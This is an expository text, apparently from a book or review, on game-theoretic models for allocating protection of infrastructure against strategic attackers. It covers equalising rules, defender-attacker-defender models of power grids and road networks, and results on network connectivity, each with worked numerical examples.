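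The analyst can also be wrong about where an attack will come from. Brown and colleagues tested JOINT DEFENDER on a hypothetical North Korean missile attack against South Korea and Japan, in which the attacker could secretly move missiles to new launch sites while the defender expected them at the old ones. When the defender had all its ships and land batteries, the expected damage was 394.4 on the model's scale of target values, whether or not the missiles moved. When the defender was missing one of its two cruisers, the expected damage was 398.5 if the missiles stayed at the expected sites and 504.3 if they moved.

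### When the attacker has different values

In the subway model, Brown and colleagues measure damage by the defender's losses and assume that the attacker values the stations in the same way. They note that if the attacker's values differ, the defence may do better than predicted. This follows from the proof, since a strike chosen for other reasons still cannot cause more than the maximum loss.

An analyst who wants to predict the attack may instead estimate what each asset is worth to the attacker, work out which one the attacker will strike, and report the defender's loss from that strike. This figure is a forecast, and a less informed attacker can cause a larger loss.

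Suppose there are two assets. The defender values the first at 10 and the second at 1, while the attacker values them at 6 and 5. The defender protects the first asset, which halves the chance that a strike on it succeeds. An attacker who sees the protection expects to gain 3 from striking the first asset and 5 from striking the second, so they strike the second and the defender loses 1. An attacker who doesn't see the protection strikes the first asset, hoping to gain 6. Half of such strikes fail, so the defender's expected loss is 5.

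This example is consistent with the proof. The defender's expected loss is 5 from a strike on the first asset and 1 from a strike on the second, so the defender is guaranteed an expected loss of at most 5, and neither attacker causes more. The forecast loss of 1 is not an upper bound. The ignorant attacker gains 3 on average instead of 5, so both sides would be better off if the attacker could see the protection. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, where any gain for the attacker is an equal loss for the defender.

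The forecast and the guarantee can also lead to different decisions. Suppose the defender can pay to reduce the chance of a successful strike on the first asset from a half to a quarter. An analyst who relies on the forecast will see no benefit, because the attacker is expected to strike the second asset. But the guaranteed loss would fall from 5 to 2.5. If the defender instead halves the chance of success at the second asset, an attacker who sees the protection expects only 2.5 from striking it, compared with 3 from the first. The attacker would then be expected to switch to the first asset, so the forecast loss rises from 1 to 5, while the guaranteed loss stays at 5.

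Small errors in estimating the attacker's values can change the forecast loss abruptly. With the first asset protected as before, an attacker who values the second at 3.1 strikes it, and the defender loses 1. An attacker who values it at 2.9 strikes the first, and the defender's expected loss is 5. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) attributes such jumps to the assumption that the attacker always makes the exactly optimal choice, even when the next best is almost as good. Its model instead has the attacker choose at random, with the highest probabilities around the presumed best choice. In the example, the forecast loss would then rise smoothly as the second asset became less attractive, passing through 3 where the attacker was equally likely to strike either asset. The guaranteed loss does not change, because it doesn't depend on the attacker's values.

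### Choosing how strong an attacker to assume

A defender who wants a guarantee must decide what the attacker can do. Brown and colleagues sometimes suppose that intelligence reports give the number of attacking teams. Otherwise, they look for a number that a real attacker is very unlikely to exceed. For a power grid, they suggest that ten substations may be a suitably conservative limit, because they doubt that terrorists could strike more than that in one region at the same time. This limit is a judgement about terrorists' abilities, and the guarantee fails if it is too low.

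In the Saudi study, Brown and colleagues worked backwards from the damage. Morgan Stanley analysts had estimated that cutting Saudi output from 8 or 9 million barrels a day to 4 million would cause economic distress worldwide. The red team looked for the smallest number of strikes needed to cut output that far and found that three were enough. A planner can then judge whether three coordinated strikes are plausible, which is easier than estimating the most an attacker could manage.

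The most cautious assumption is that the attacker can strike everything. In *A Robust Stackelberg Game for Cyber-Security Investment in Networked Control Systems* (2021), a defender who doesn't know the attacker's resources prepares for an attack on all parts of the network at once. An attacker who strikes everything has no target to choose, so the defender doesn't need backward induction and faces the same problem as without an adversary. In the five-asset example, the loss is the total value of the unprotected assets, and a defender with a budget of 4 protects B and C, just as against the storm.

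A defender can also weight the possible sizes of attack by how likely they are. In *Scalable and Optimal Security Allocation in Networks against Stealthy Injection Attacks* (2024), the defender works out the worst case for each number of attacked points in a network and assumes that attacks needing fewer resources are more likely. In the example, if the attacker has either one strike or two, protecting A gives the lower average loss unless the probability of two strikes is above two thirds, so a defender who assumes smaller attacks are more likely would protect A. The average does not bound the loss from a single attack, but the worst-case loss for each number of strikes still bounds the loss from an attack of that size.

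A defender who has no probabilities for the size of the attack can look for a plan that does tolerably well against every size in some range. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, developed this approach in *Robust preallocated preferential defense*, and Bracken and colleagues applied it to the 1,000 targets. For any attack of 1,000 to 12,000 missiles, their plan saves at least 65 percent as many targets as the best plan for that size. Against 7,000 missiles, where the plan for 3,000 saves nothing, it saves 162 targets on average. But against 3,000 missiles it saves 372, compared with 571 for the plan made for that attack.

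The defender still has to choose the range of strikes to plan for, and that choice can change which targets are best to protect. With a budget of 4 and one to three strikes, the loss from protecting A is never more than about 21 percent above the smallest possible, while the loss from protecting B and C can be 25 percent above it. If the range extends to four strikes, the figure for A rises to about 29 percent, and protecting B and C becomes the better choice.

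The defender can also limit the damage per weapon instead of the total. In *Integer Prim-Read Solutions to a Class of Target Defense Problems*, an unknown number of missiles arrive one after another, and the defender uses as few interceptors as possible while keeping the expected damage per missile below a set limit. For the five assets with complete protection, a limit of 6 per strike means protecting A and B, however many strikes come. This caps the damage at 12 from two strikes and 18 from three, but the actual worst cases are 9 and 10 because C can be destroyed only once.

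Occasionally a defence is good enough that the number of strikes hardly matters. Brown and colleagues studied the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency store of crude oil. With no defence, destroying just its two storage sites would stop all output. Protecting everything within ten miles of each site would preserve three quarters of the capacity "for any conceivable number of attacks".

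## Spreading partial protection over several assets

### The equalising rule

With partial protection, the defender has to decide how much to spend on each asset. If the defender spends x_i on asset i, a strike on it succeeds with probability p_i(x_i), which falls as x_i rises, and does expected damage of v_i p_i(x_i). The attacker has one strike, sees the amounts, and hits the asset where the expected damage is largest.

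To find the best defence, choose a ceiling t and work out the cost of keeping the expected damage at or below t everywhere. An asset that is already at or below t needs no spending. Every other asset needs the amount x_i that solves

v_i p_i(x_i) = t.

Lowering the ceiling t raises the total cost, so the defender lowers it until the budget is used up. No other defence can do better, because any lower ceiling would cost more than the defender has. Under this *equalising rule*, the defender cuts the most attractive assets down to a common level and leaves alone those already worth less. The rule extends the threshold method for complete protection to adjustable amounts of protection, and makes precise Owen's advice to leave no soft spot.

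Suppose that p = exp(−x) for each of the five assets, so that every unit spent on an asset cuts the chance of a successful strike to 37 percent of what it was. The amount needed on asset i is then the natural logarithm of v_i/t. The first 0.22 of the budget all goes to A and brings it down from 10 to 8, level with B. The next 0.58 is for A and B in equal shares, until both stand at 6, level with C. From there the three share equally. A budget of 1 therefore satisfies

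ln(10/t) + ln(8/t) + ln(6/t) = 1,

so t³ = 480/e and t is about 5.61. D joins only when t reaches 3, at a budget of about 2.88.

| Budget | A | B | C | D | Expected loss | Loss with the same number of complete protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0 | 5.61 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0 | 4.02 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 1.01 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 2.91 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 1.26 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 2.27 | 1 |
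| 5 | 1.73 | 1.51 | 1.22 | 0.53 | 1.76 | 0 |

The last two columns measure the budget in different units, so they don't establish that partial protection is better on a small budget and worse on a large one. One complete protection stops every strike on an asset, while one unit of partial protection spent on a single asset leaves a strike a 37 percent chance of success. If each unit of partial protection had twice the effect, with p = exp(−2x), a budget of 1 would reduce the expected loss to 4.02. The two kinds of protection also differ in risk. With one complete protection, the defender loses 8 for certain. With one unit of partial protection spread over several assets, an attacker who strikes A has a 56 percent chance of destroying it, for a loss of 10, and otherwise causes no loss. A defender who could not survive the loss of A might prefer the certain loss of 8.

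A fairer comparison keeps the earlier prices, 3 for A and 2 for each of the others, but lets the defender buy partial protection, so that spending half the price halves the chance of a successful strike. With 4 to spend, a defender who can only buy full protection covers A and loses 8. One who can buy fractions spends 1.98 on A, 1.15 on B and 0.87 on C, and the expected loss is 3.40 whichever of the three the attacker strikes. The gain comes entirely from being able to buy fractions, so it disappears if partial protection doesn't make a strike less likely to succeed.

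Divisible protection also avoids two problems that arise with complete protection. Each extra unit in the table saves less than the one before (4.39, then 1.59, 1.11, 0.64 and 0.50), whereas the savings from complete protections did not always shrink. With partial protection, they shrink whenever each further unit spent on any asset reduces its risk by less than the last. No asset loses protection as the budget grows, so the defender never has to undo an earlier purchase.

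Dividing the money in proportion to value does much worse. With a budget of 1, A would get 10/28 of it, and a strike there would still do expected damage of 7.0. The equalising rule limits expected damage to the same level with about half the money. In the working paper *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006), Powell criticised the US Department of Homeland Security on related grounds. The department recognised that terrorists adapt, but its method of allocating money did not treat them as fully strategic, which Powell concluded could seriously misdirect defensive spending.

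### When the attacker ranks the assets differently

Powell published the fuller treatment the next year, with a baseline that has the structure used so far. In *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, Powell (2009) then let the two sides value the sites differently. (In a Blotto game, two sides divide their forces among several fronts, usually at the same moment.) The defender still spreads protection to equalise the sites, but now by their worth to the attacker. Among the sites that tie, the attacker strikes the one that hurts the defender least.

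Even when the game is not zero-sum, the defender should consider the attacker's gains, because they determine which asset the attacker strikes. Take the two assets from the discussion of forecasts and guarantees, which the defender values at 10 and 1 and the attacker at 6 and 5. The defender would like the attacker to strike the second asset, and would also like to protect that asset as heavily as possible without driving the attacker to the first. The defender can therefore add protection to the second asset only until the attacker is indifferent between the two. With a budget of 1 and p = exp(−x), the defender spends 0.59 on the first asset and 0.41 on the second. The attacker then gains 3.32 from striking either asset, and the defender loses 0.66 if the attacker strikes the second.

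If a tie would lead the attacker to strike the first asset, the defender can break it by moving a little protection from the second asset to the first, which makes the second strictly more attractive. But the defender has to know the attacker's values. If the attacker strikes the first asset anyway, the defender loses 5.54. A defender who ignored the attacker's values would put the whole budget on the first asset and would lose at most 3.68. Ushakov (2006), in *Counter-Terrorism*, recommends such a minimax criterion when the terrorists' intentions are uncertain.

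### Chance, attackers and several kinds of protection

Whether the best defence against an attacker differs from the best defence against a storm depends on how protection works. With p = exp(−x), the two are the same if the storm is equally likely to hit any asset. The next small sum spent on an asset removes damage in proportion to the damage still expected there, so a defender facing the storm would also bring A, B and C down to a common level. The same allocation is best against several simultaneous strikes on different assets.

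The answer changes if each unit of money removes a fixed amount of damage, as in the example with fractions. Against the storm, the defender should spend each unit where it removes the most damage, which means 2 for complete protection of B and the remaining 2 for A. The average loss from the storm is then 2.67, compared with 2.84 under the equalising plan. But an attacker who saw the storm plan would strike C and cause a loss of 6, compared with 3.40 under the equalising plan.

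Powell's 2007 article also covers threats that are partly strategic and partly natural, such as the danger to public health from both bioterrorism and new diseases. Suppose the defender in the example will face either the attacker or the storm. Of the two plans, the equalising plan has the lower expected loss if the chance of facing the attacker is above about 6 percent. A mixture of the plans may do better than either, but even a modest chance of an attack moves the best defence closer to the one suited to an attacker.

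Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, extended this linear model to several kinds of protection. A unit of resource j at site i removes a_ij from the damage b_i, each resource has its own limit, and the defender minimises the greatest damage that remains. A single linear program finds the best plan:

min θ, subject to θ + Σ_j a_ij x_ij ≥ b_i for every site i, and Σ_i x_ij ≤ C_j for every resource j.

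With one resource, this gives x_i = (b_i − θ)/a_i for every site where b_i exceeds θ, and zero elsewhere. The same formula applies when protection is assigned at random, with x_i as the probability that site i is protected. The attacker in this model does not see the allocation, but the defender's best plan minimises the maximum damage, so the defender could publish it without doing worse.

They proved that with one resource, a larger budget never requires the defender to withdraw protection from any site, but with two resources it can. In their example, the sites start with damage of 2 and 1, and the resources are guards and cameras. A unit of guards removes 1 at the first site or 0.6 at the second, and a unit of cameras removes 0.8 or 0.2. A defender with one unit of guards and no cameras puts the guards at the first site, which leaves damage of 1 at each. If two units of cameras then arrive,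 the best plan moves the guards to the second site and puts all the cameras at the first, which leaves 0.4 at each. If the guards stay at the first site, the defender cannot reduce the larger of the two damages below 0.68. Cameras remove little damage at the second site, so it is better to use them at the first and move the guards.

If only one resource becomes more plentiful, there is always a best plan that takes none of that resource away from any site. In the example, the guards move, but no cameras would have to. With m kinds of resource, there is also always a best plan in which at most m − 1 sites use more than one kind.

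### Measures that cover every site

A defender can also spend money on border defence, intelligence or operations against the attackers themselves, which protect every site at once if they succeed. Powell's 2007 article adds this option to the baseline model. With p = exp(−x), a unit spent on one asset cuts its expected damage by 63 percent. The same unit cuts the damage to each asset by 39 percent when split between two, and by 28 percent when split among three. Under the equalising rule, each asset that reaches the common level therefore makes the next reduction more expensive, while the price of border defence stays the same.

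Suppose each unit spent at the border cuts the chance that an attack gets through by a third. A unit spent there then reduces the expected loss less than a unit spent protecting one or two assets, but more than a unit spread over three. The defender should spend a total of 0.80 on A and B, to bring them down to C's level of 6, and anything beyond that on the border. With a budget of 2, the expected loss is 3.69, compared with 4.02 if all the money goes to the assets. C gets no protection of its own, although it is now as attractive as A and B. With a hundred equally attractive assets, a unit spread among them would cut the expected loss by only 1 percent, so even a weak border measure would be better.

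This argument assumes that attackers have to pass through the places that border spending protects. If they are already inside the country, only protection at the assets still applies.

### An attacker who decides how hard to try

Up to this point, the attacker's strength has been fixed. Zhuang and Bier let the attacker choose a level of effort, at a cost. In their main example, an attacker who spends a against protection d succeeds with chance

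a / [10(a + d + c)],

where c is the security that the target has before the defender spends anything. The attacker weighs the chance of success, multiplied by the value of the target, against the effort.

Suppose c = 1 and the attacker values the target at 500. If the defender spends nothing, the attacker puts in about 6.1 units of effort and has an 8.6 percent chance of success. If the defender spends 11.5, the attacker more than doubles the effort, to 12.5, and the chance falls to 5.0 percent. It would have fallen to 3.3 percent if the effort had stayed at 6.1. As the defender spends more than 11.5, the attacker's effort falls, and the attacker gives up when spending reaches 49.

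If the defender also values the target at 500, the best choice is to spend 11.5, the level at which the attacker tries hardest. The expected loss and the spending then total 36.5, compared with 42.9 for no protection and 49 for complete deterrence. So a defender cannot conclude that protection was a mistake just because attackers try harder.

Deterrence is much cheaper against an attacker who values the target less. If the attacker values it at 25 and the defender still values it at 500, the defender expects to lose about 18.4 without protection, but spending 1.5 on visible protection makes the attacker stay away. Hidden protection can't do this, because if the attacker were going to stay away, the defender would have no reason to spend anything, and an attacker who realised this would attack. When neither side sees the other's choice, the defender spends about 1.3 and still suffers some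 attacks, for a total cost of about 3.7. Zhuang and Bier therefore generally advise defenders to advertise their protection. Their proof requires the attacker to have a single best response to the protection the defender would choose if it were hidden.

A defender who also spends money on protection against natural disasters should make the last unit spent on each threat equally useful, as in Powell's model. The usefulness of protection against attack depends partly on how the attacker reacts. If protection makes the attacker try harder, it is less useful than it would be if the attacker did not react, which favours spending on disasters.

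Adding a target can also change which threat the defender protects an existing target against. In one example, the defender values two targets at 200 and 150, while the attacker values them at 100 and 3,000. Both sides find each extra unit of spending more burdensome than the last, and neither sees the other's choice. If only the first target existed, the defender would spend 1 on protecting it from attack and nothing on protecting it from disasters. When the second target is added, the attacker ignores the first, and the defender spends 0.4 on protecting the first from disasters and nothing on protecting it from attack. The defender also spends 0.5 on protecting the second from attack.

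Zhuang and Bier conclude that protecting individual targets from terrorism becomes less cost-effective as the number of targets grows, and that the Department of Homeland Security may have put too much emphasis on terrorism. They exempt measures such as intelligence and border security. They offer the model for qualitative insight only, because its parameters are hard to estimate, and the conclusion depends heavily on one of its assumptions. If each unit of effort costs the attacker the same, and both sides are risk-neutral and have unlimited budgets, the game splits into a separate game for each target. The attacker then already attacks every target worth the effort, so protecting one does not divert attacks to another. Protection diverts attacks only if the attacker's means are scarce. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints* studies this case, with limited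 budgets on both sides.

An attacker's attitude to risk can also link targets. An attacker who likes gambles may strike two targets together when neither would be worth striking alone. Zhuang and Bier suggest that this may help explain why the September 11 attackers went for four targets at once. Their suggestion fits the facts, but the attackers may simply have had enough people for four targets.

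### Attacks that use up the assets

All these games end after one round of attacks. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker–Defender Attrition Game* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) instead studies a game in which the attacker strikes once in each period. The defender divides protection among the surviving assets by setting the probability that each is covered, and the attacker sees these probabilities. A strike permanently destroys an uncovered asset but leaves a covered one standing. The defender then divides protection again among the remaining assets.

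The effect on the equalising rule can be strange. The paper's worked example has three assets, two periods and one unit of protection. The attacker gains 1 by destroying the first asset and loses nothing if a strike on it fails. For each of the other two, the attacker gains 4 if the strike succeeds and loses 7 if it fails. In the last period the equalising rule applies as usual: the defender protects the assets with probabilities 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31, and a strike on any of them has the same expected value to the attacker, about 0.62.

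In the first period, the attacker also has to consider which assets will remain. If all three survive, the attacker can expect to gain 0.62 in the next period. If the first is destroyed, the defender can concentrate on the other two, and the attacker can expect to lose 1.5. Destroying the first asset therefore gains the attacker 1 now but lowers their expected future payoff by about 2.12. The attacker would rather strike it and fail than destroy it, so covering it makes it a more attractive target. The defender's best plan is to leave the first asset uncovered, cover each of the others with probability 0.45, and leave a tenth of the protection unused. Any more protection on the other two would lead the attacker to strike the first, whose loss would hurt the defender badly.

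This happens only if the players give the next period at least 0.47 of the weight of the present one, and only if the attacker must strike in every period. Iqbal and colleagues showed in the October 2026 version of the paper that if the attacker may hold back, the defender in this example goes back to covering all three assets and using all the protection. They then searched several thousand randomly generated games of the same size in which the attacker could hold back, and found none where covering an asset made it more attractive. Whether it ever can is still unknown. Forced strikes make sense for an army already committed to battle, but much less for poachers or illegal fishing crews, who can stay at home.

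## When assets depend on one another

In the games so far, each asset has had its own value, and the damage from two strikes has been the sum of the damage each would do alone. This assumption suits monuments or separate cities, but not the parts of a power grid or a road network. When one power line fails, neighbouring lines may carry its load and nobody loses supply, but if those lines have already failed, losing it can black out a district. The attacker therefore looks for the most damaging combination of undefended assets, which need not include the most valuable one.

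### Damage from combinations

Suppose that B and C in the five-asset example are two lines supplying the same district, and that either can carry the whole load. Losing one of them now causes no loss of value, while losing both causes a loss of 14, the sum of their old values. A, D and E are still worth 10, 3 and 1. An attacker with one strike hits A. An attacker with two strikes hits B and C, because that causes a loss of 14, while hitting A and D causes a loss of 13.

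Brown and colleagues found this pattern in the exercise where students used passenger revenues to plan an attack on an airline. The most damaging single airport to close was in a city they call A, but the most damaging pair was in cities B and C.

The defender's priorities also change with the number of strikes. Suppose that every asset costs the same to protect and the defender can protect only one. Against one strike, the defender should protect A, which cuts the loss to 3. Against two strikes, it should protect B or C, for a loss of 13 instead of 14. When assets are independent and cost the same to protect, protecting them in order of value is right for any number of strikes, but here no single order is right for every number. The defender also never needs to protect both B and C, because destroying one gains the attacker nothing while the other stands.

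Researchers looked for a network's most important link before they looked for its most important combination of links. Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, in *Sometimes There Is No "Most-Vital" Arc*, trace the search for a single link to RAND, where researchers in the 1950s studied how much military material the Soviet railways could carry towards a war with NATO. In 1963 Wollmer, a RAND researcher, looked for the link whose removal would most reduce a rail network's capacity, later known as the most-vital arc. Finding this link is little help against an attacker with several strikes. In the example, A is the most damaging single target but is not in the most damaging pair.

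### Three moves instead of two

To work out what a combination of strikes would cost, the analyst needs a model of how the system runs afterwards. Brown and colleagues therefore add a third move. The defender hardens some assets, the attacker sees this and strikes, and the operator then reroutes power, oil or traffic as well as the damage allows. They call this a *defender-attacker-defender model*, because the operator is on the defender's side. In their notation w is the defence, x the attack and y the operating plan, so x and y no longer mean what they meant in the subway model. The problem is

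min over w of [ max over x of [ min over y of c·y ] ].

It is easiest to read from the inside out. The operating plan y lists the flow on each line, the output of each generator and any unmet demand. The costs c include a heavy penalty for unmet demand. Supply and demand must balance at every junction, and the flow on line k cannot exceed u_k(1 − x_k), where u_k is the line's capacity and x_k is 1 if the attacker has destroyed it. In the example, an operator who loses B moves B's whole load to C. Power grid operators already solve versions of this inner problem routinely, perhaps thousands of times a day, to check that the grid could survive the failure of any one component.

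The attacker can foresee the rerouting and chooses the strikes that leave the operator with the highest cost. The defender chooses w to minimise that cost. If the defender hardens line k (sets w_k to 1), the attacker cannot destroy it.

The assumption about the operator is less cautious than the one about the attacker. Assuming that the attacker does the greatest possible damage can only overstate the loss, but assuming that the operator responds perfectly can understate it. If control-room staff react slowly or badly, the real loss may exceed the model's guaranteed maximum. Brown and colleagues see no difficulty in assuming efficient operation, and say that a simple change to the cost function can allow for some kinds of inefficiency, though the guarantee still depends on getting that allowance right.

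### Finding the best defence

With the defence fixed, the attacker's problem can be solved by taking the dual of a linear program, as in the subway model, after one adjustment. The attack changes the capacities, so taking the dual directly would multiply the unknown attack variables by the unknown dual variables. The analyst instead leaves the capacities unchanged and adds a penalty p_k for each unit sent along a destroyed line, set high enough that the operator would never use it. The cost per unit on line k becomes c_k + p_k x_k. Taking the dual then turns the operator's minimisation into a maximisation, which can be combined with the attacker's in a single mixed-integer linear program.

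The defender's choice cannot be merged in the same way, because the attacks must be whole numbers and the attacker's problem has no exact dual. Boggio Tomasaz and colleagues proved that a standard version of the grid-defence problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even if every line costs the same to harden. As with knapsack interdiction, an ordinary integer program of reasonable size is therefore very unlikely to exist.

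Analysts instead split the problem in two and go back and forth between the parts. Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense*, set out the method in full:

1. Propose a defence, starting with no protection at all.
2. Find the most damaging attack on it. The resulting loss is the guaranteed loss of that defence, so the best defence can do no worse. The smallest such loss found so far is the upper bound.
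3. Add the attack to a list.
4. Find the defence that does best against the attacks on the list. Its loss is a lower bound, because ignoring the other attacks can only make the defender's position look better than it is.
5. If the two bounds meet, or come close enough, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the new defence.

After K attacks x¹, …, x^K, the problem in step 4 is

min z over w, y¹, …, y^K, subject to z ≥ c·y^k for every k,

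where y^k is an operating plan that is possible under defence w after attack x^k. Each attack has its own operating plan because the operator will know what has failed before rerouting anything.

With B and C backing each other up, two strikes and two protections, the method runs as follows.

| Round | Defence proposed | Best attack on it | Loss | Upper bound | Lower bound after adding the attack |
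|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | B and C | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 2 | B and E | A and D | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 | A and B | D and E | 4 | 4 | 4 |

After round 1, the only listed attack is on B and C. Protecting either one defeats it, so the choice of B and E is arbitrary. After round 2, protecting A and B looks best, with a loss of 3 from the attack on A and D. In round 3, the analyst finds that the attacker can do slightly more damage by striking D and E. Every defence now loses at least 4 to one of the three listed attacks, so the search ends. The analyst has solved three attack problems instead of one for each of the ten pairs that could be protected.

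In a bad case the list could grow to include every possible attack. The bounds make it possible to stop early with a known margin of error, and Alderson and his co-authors stopped when the two bounds were within 1 percent of each other.

### A test on a hypothetical grid

Brown and colleagues tried the model on a test grid that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers publishes for researchers. It has 48 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect), 69 lines, 10 transformers and 66 generating units, arranged in two nearly identical areas, A and B. For simplicity, they assumed that the attacker can strike only lines, that demand is constant and that all lines take equally long to repair. Where two lines share the same towers, a strike on one brings down both. The attacker has four strikes, and the defender can make eight lines invulnerable. Each megawatt-hour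 of unmet demand costs $1,000.

| Defence | Lines protected | Attacker's best strikes | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | A18, A21, A23, A26 | $915,023 |
| Best | A18, A23, A32-1, A33-1, B21, B23, B27, B28 | A11, A12-1, B11, B12-1 | $421,028 |
| Rule of thumb | A18, A21, A23, A26, A27, A28, B21, B28 | A12-1, B18, B23, B26 | $538,192 |

Under a rule of thumb that many planners would find natural, the defender finds the worst attack on the unprotected grid, protects every line it would hit, and spends the rest of the budget as well as possible. This costs 28 percent more than the best defence.

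The rule fails because the damage from the worst attack depends on losing its four lines together. Of these, the best defence protects only A18 and A23, after which the attacker has better targets than A21 and A26. A defender who protects all four has two fewer protections for the rest of the grid. The attacker then strikes B18, B23 and B26, the counterparts of three of those lines in the other area. The best defence also protects B23.

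The same mistake occurs on a larger scale in the five-asset example. With two protections against two strikes, a defender who follows the rule of thumb protects B and C, the targets of the worst attack, and loses 13 when A and D fall. Protecting A and B would have cut the loss to 4.

The 28 percent figure comes from one grid, one defence budget and one size of attack, so it is weak evidence of the usual penalty. But the test favoured the rule, because Brown and colleagues let the computer choose the other four lines optimally. They doubt that a planner who had started with the wrong four would do as well.

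### Defences that do not build on one another

Alderson and his co-authors applied their method to a version of Königsberg, the Prussian city whose seven bridges the mathematician Leonhard Euler made famous. In their model, 7,600 travellers cross the city on a busy morning, and the average trip takes 37.6 minutes. The travellers spread themselves over the surviving bridges and roads without a central operator, and the model assumes they do so in the way that minimises their total travel time, allowing for congestion. Real drivers, who each look for their own fastest route, would probably do somewhat worse.

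Traffic is a poor guide to how much harm losing a bridge would do. The busiest bridge, d, is only the third most damaging to lose. Losing c, which ranks third for traffic, does the most damage, adding 9.2 minutes to the average trip. Destroying both c and d adds 44.5 minutes, compared with 18.9 for two bridges chosen at random.

| Bridges protected | Best choice against two strikes | Average trip (minutes) | Best choice against three strikes | Average trip (minutes) |
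|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 75.9 | any | some travellers cut off |
| 2 | b, d | 65.3 | c, f | 103.4 |
| 3 | b, c, d | 58.9 | b, d, g | 70.5 |
| 4 | b, c, f, g | 55.0 | b, d, f, g | 59.2 |

If the attacker can strike two bridges, the best single bridge to protect is not in the best pair. If the attacker can strike three, the best pair and the best trio have no bridge in common. Every bridge costs the same to protect, so these changes come from how the bridges depend on one another. A city that hardens one bridge each year, choosing the best one at the time, can therefore end up with a worse defence than a city that decides its final budget first. Alderson and his co-authors do not report how much worse, and the difference may be small.

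New construction can also change which existing bridge is best to protect. If the city faces two strikes and can protect one bridge, upgrading two road segments as well would reduce the average trip from 75.9 to 68.5 minutes. Building an eighth, invulnerable bridge would reduce it to 53.5 minutes and make d, rather than c, the best existing bridge to protect.

The calculations for the table took less than 20 minutes on a laptop. Each case required solving 3 to 12 attack problems, compared with 7 to 35 for checking every defence.

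### Larger systems

Real networks are far bigger than Königsberg or the test grid. In 2006 Brown and colleagues could find the worst attack on a full-scale grid but not the best defence. In 2011 Alderson and colleagues reported that a team including Salmerón, one of Brown's co-authors, had solved some large, realistic grid problems, though without fully explaining how.

Leitner, Ljubić and colleagues (2021), in *An Exact Method for Fortification Games*, keep the problem in step 4 small by leaving out the operating plans. For each listed attack x̂, they add a single constraint on the loss θ,

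θ ≥ Φ(x̂) − Σ d_i x̂_i w_i.

Here Φ(x̂) is the loss from the attack if nothing is protected, and d_i is the most that striking asset i can add to the operator's cost. If an attack causes a loss of 100 and includes two links that can add at most 30 and 20 to the cost, a defender who protects both still loses at least 50. The algorithm also tightens these constraints where possible, and stops searching for the worst attack on a proposed defence once it finds one bad enough to rule that defence out.

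They tested the method on road networks in which the operator wants the shortest route between two points and each strike delays traffic on one link. The largest network, which covers New Jersey, has 330,386 junctions and 1,202,458 one-way links. With three protections and three strikes, the method took about 14 minutes on average. With seven protections and five strikes, it averaged nearly three hours, and two of the nine cases were unfinished after four hours. The method solved 159 of the 162 road problems within four hours, while an earlier method by Lozano and Smith solved 156. The new method was usually faster, but on the New Jersey network with five strikes the earlier one took less time on average.

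How hard the game is to solve depends more on the difficulty of the operator's own problem than on the size of the network. Finding a shortest route is easy, but when Leitner and colleagues gave the operator a knapsack problem instead, five of 100 instances were unfinished after an hour, although none had more than 55 items. Boggio Tomasaz and colleagues proved that this knapsack game is complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above grid defence.

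These methods treat each asset as either fully protected or not protected. *A Successive Refinement Algorithm for Tri-Level Stochastic Defender-Attacker Problems* (2024) drops that assumption in a small network where each side has six units to allocate and can put up to two on any link. A link is more likely to survive the more units the defender puts on it and the fewer the attacker does. The standard plan concentrates the defender's units on three links and gives an expected flow through the network of about 10 after the attacker's best response, while a better plan spreads the units more widely and gives 19.7.

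### Which points hold a network together

Computation gives the best defence of one network at a time. Economists have looked for general rules by simplifying what a network is worth. One simplification is to assume that all that matters is whether the network stays in one piece. A *minimal cut set* is a set of nodes whose removal splits the network, where removing only some of them would not. Kovenock and Roberson (2015) note in *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity* that, under this assumption, the network survives if and only if the defender holds at least one node in every minimal cut set. This is why protecting B alone was enough to keep its district supplied.

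*How do you defend a network?* (Dziubiński and Goyal, 2017) allows for partial damage. Each connected piece of the network has a value that rises faster than its size, such as the square of the number of nodes. A protected node cannot be destroyed, and the attacker sees which nodes are protected, but each side now pays for every node it protects or strikes. Under the square rule, a hub joined to three outer nodes is worth 4² = 16. Losing an outer node leaves a connected piece of three, worth 9, while losing the hub leaves three isolated nodes, worth 3 in total. If a strike costs the attacker between 7 and 13, only the hub is worth striking, and a defender who protects it doesn't need to protect any other node.

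Dziubiński and Goyal prove a general version of this. If removing a node without splitting the network is not worth the cost of a strike, the defender never needs to protect more nodes than the smallest set containing a node from every cut set that is worth attacking. If it is worth the cost, the defender should either protect the whole network or protect just enough nodes to block some of the cut sets. Protecting a few extra nodes to keep a piece of the network large is never best, because if one such node is worth protecting, so are all the others.

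The defender may still do better to leave a critical node unprotected, a move they call the "queen sacrifice". In one of their examples, nine of ten nodes form a tightly connected core, the tenth is linked to only one of them, and a strike costs 16. If the defender protects nothing, the attacker strikes the connecting node, leaving a core of eight and one isolated node, worth 65 in total. If the defender protects the connecting node, the attacker strikes two other members of the core instead, leaving eight connected nodes worth 64, so the defender has paid for protection and ended up slightly worse off.

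Extra links can also hurt the defender. In another example, the network has 12 nodes and is worth 144. Protecting a node costs 50 and striking one costs 25. The defender protects one node, and the attacker strikes another and splits the network, which leaves 101, or 51 after the cost of protection. A second strike would reduce the value only to 82, which does not justify spending another 25. With an added link that lets traffic bypass the struck node, one strike no longer splits the network. Two strikes still reduce its value to 82, and the attacker will spend 50 to cause a loss of 62. The defender now does best by protecting both of the nodes the attacker would strike, which deters any attack but leaves only 44 after costs.

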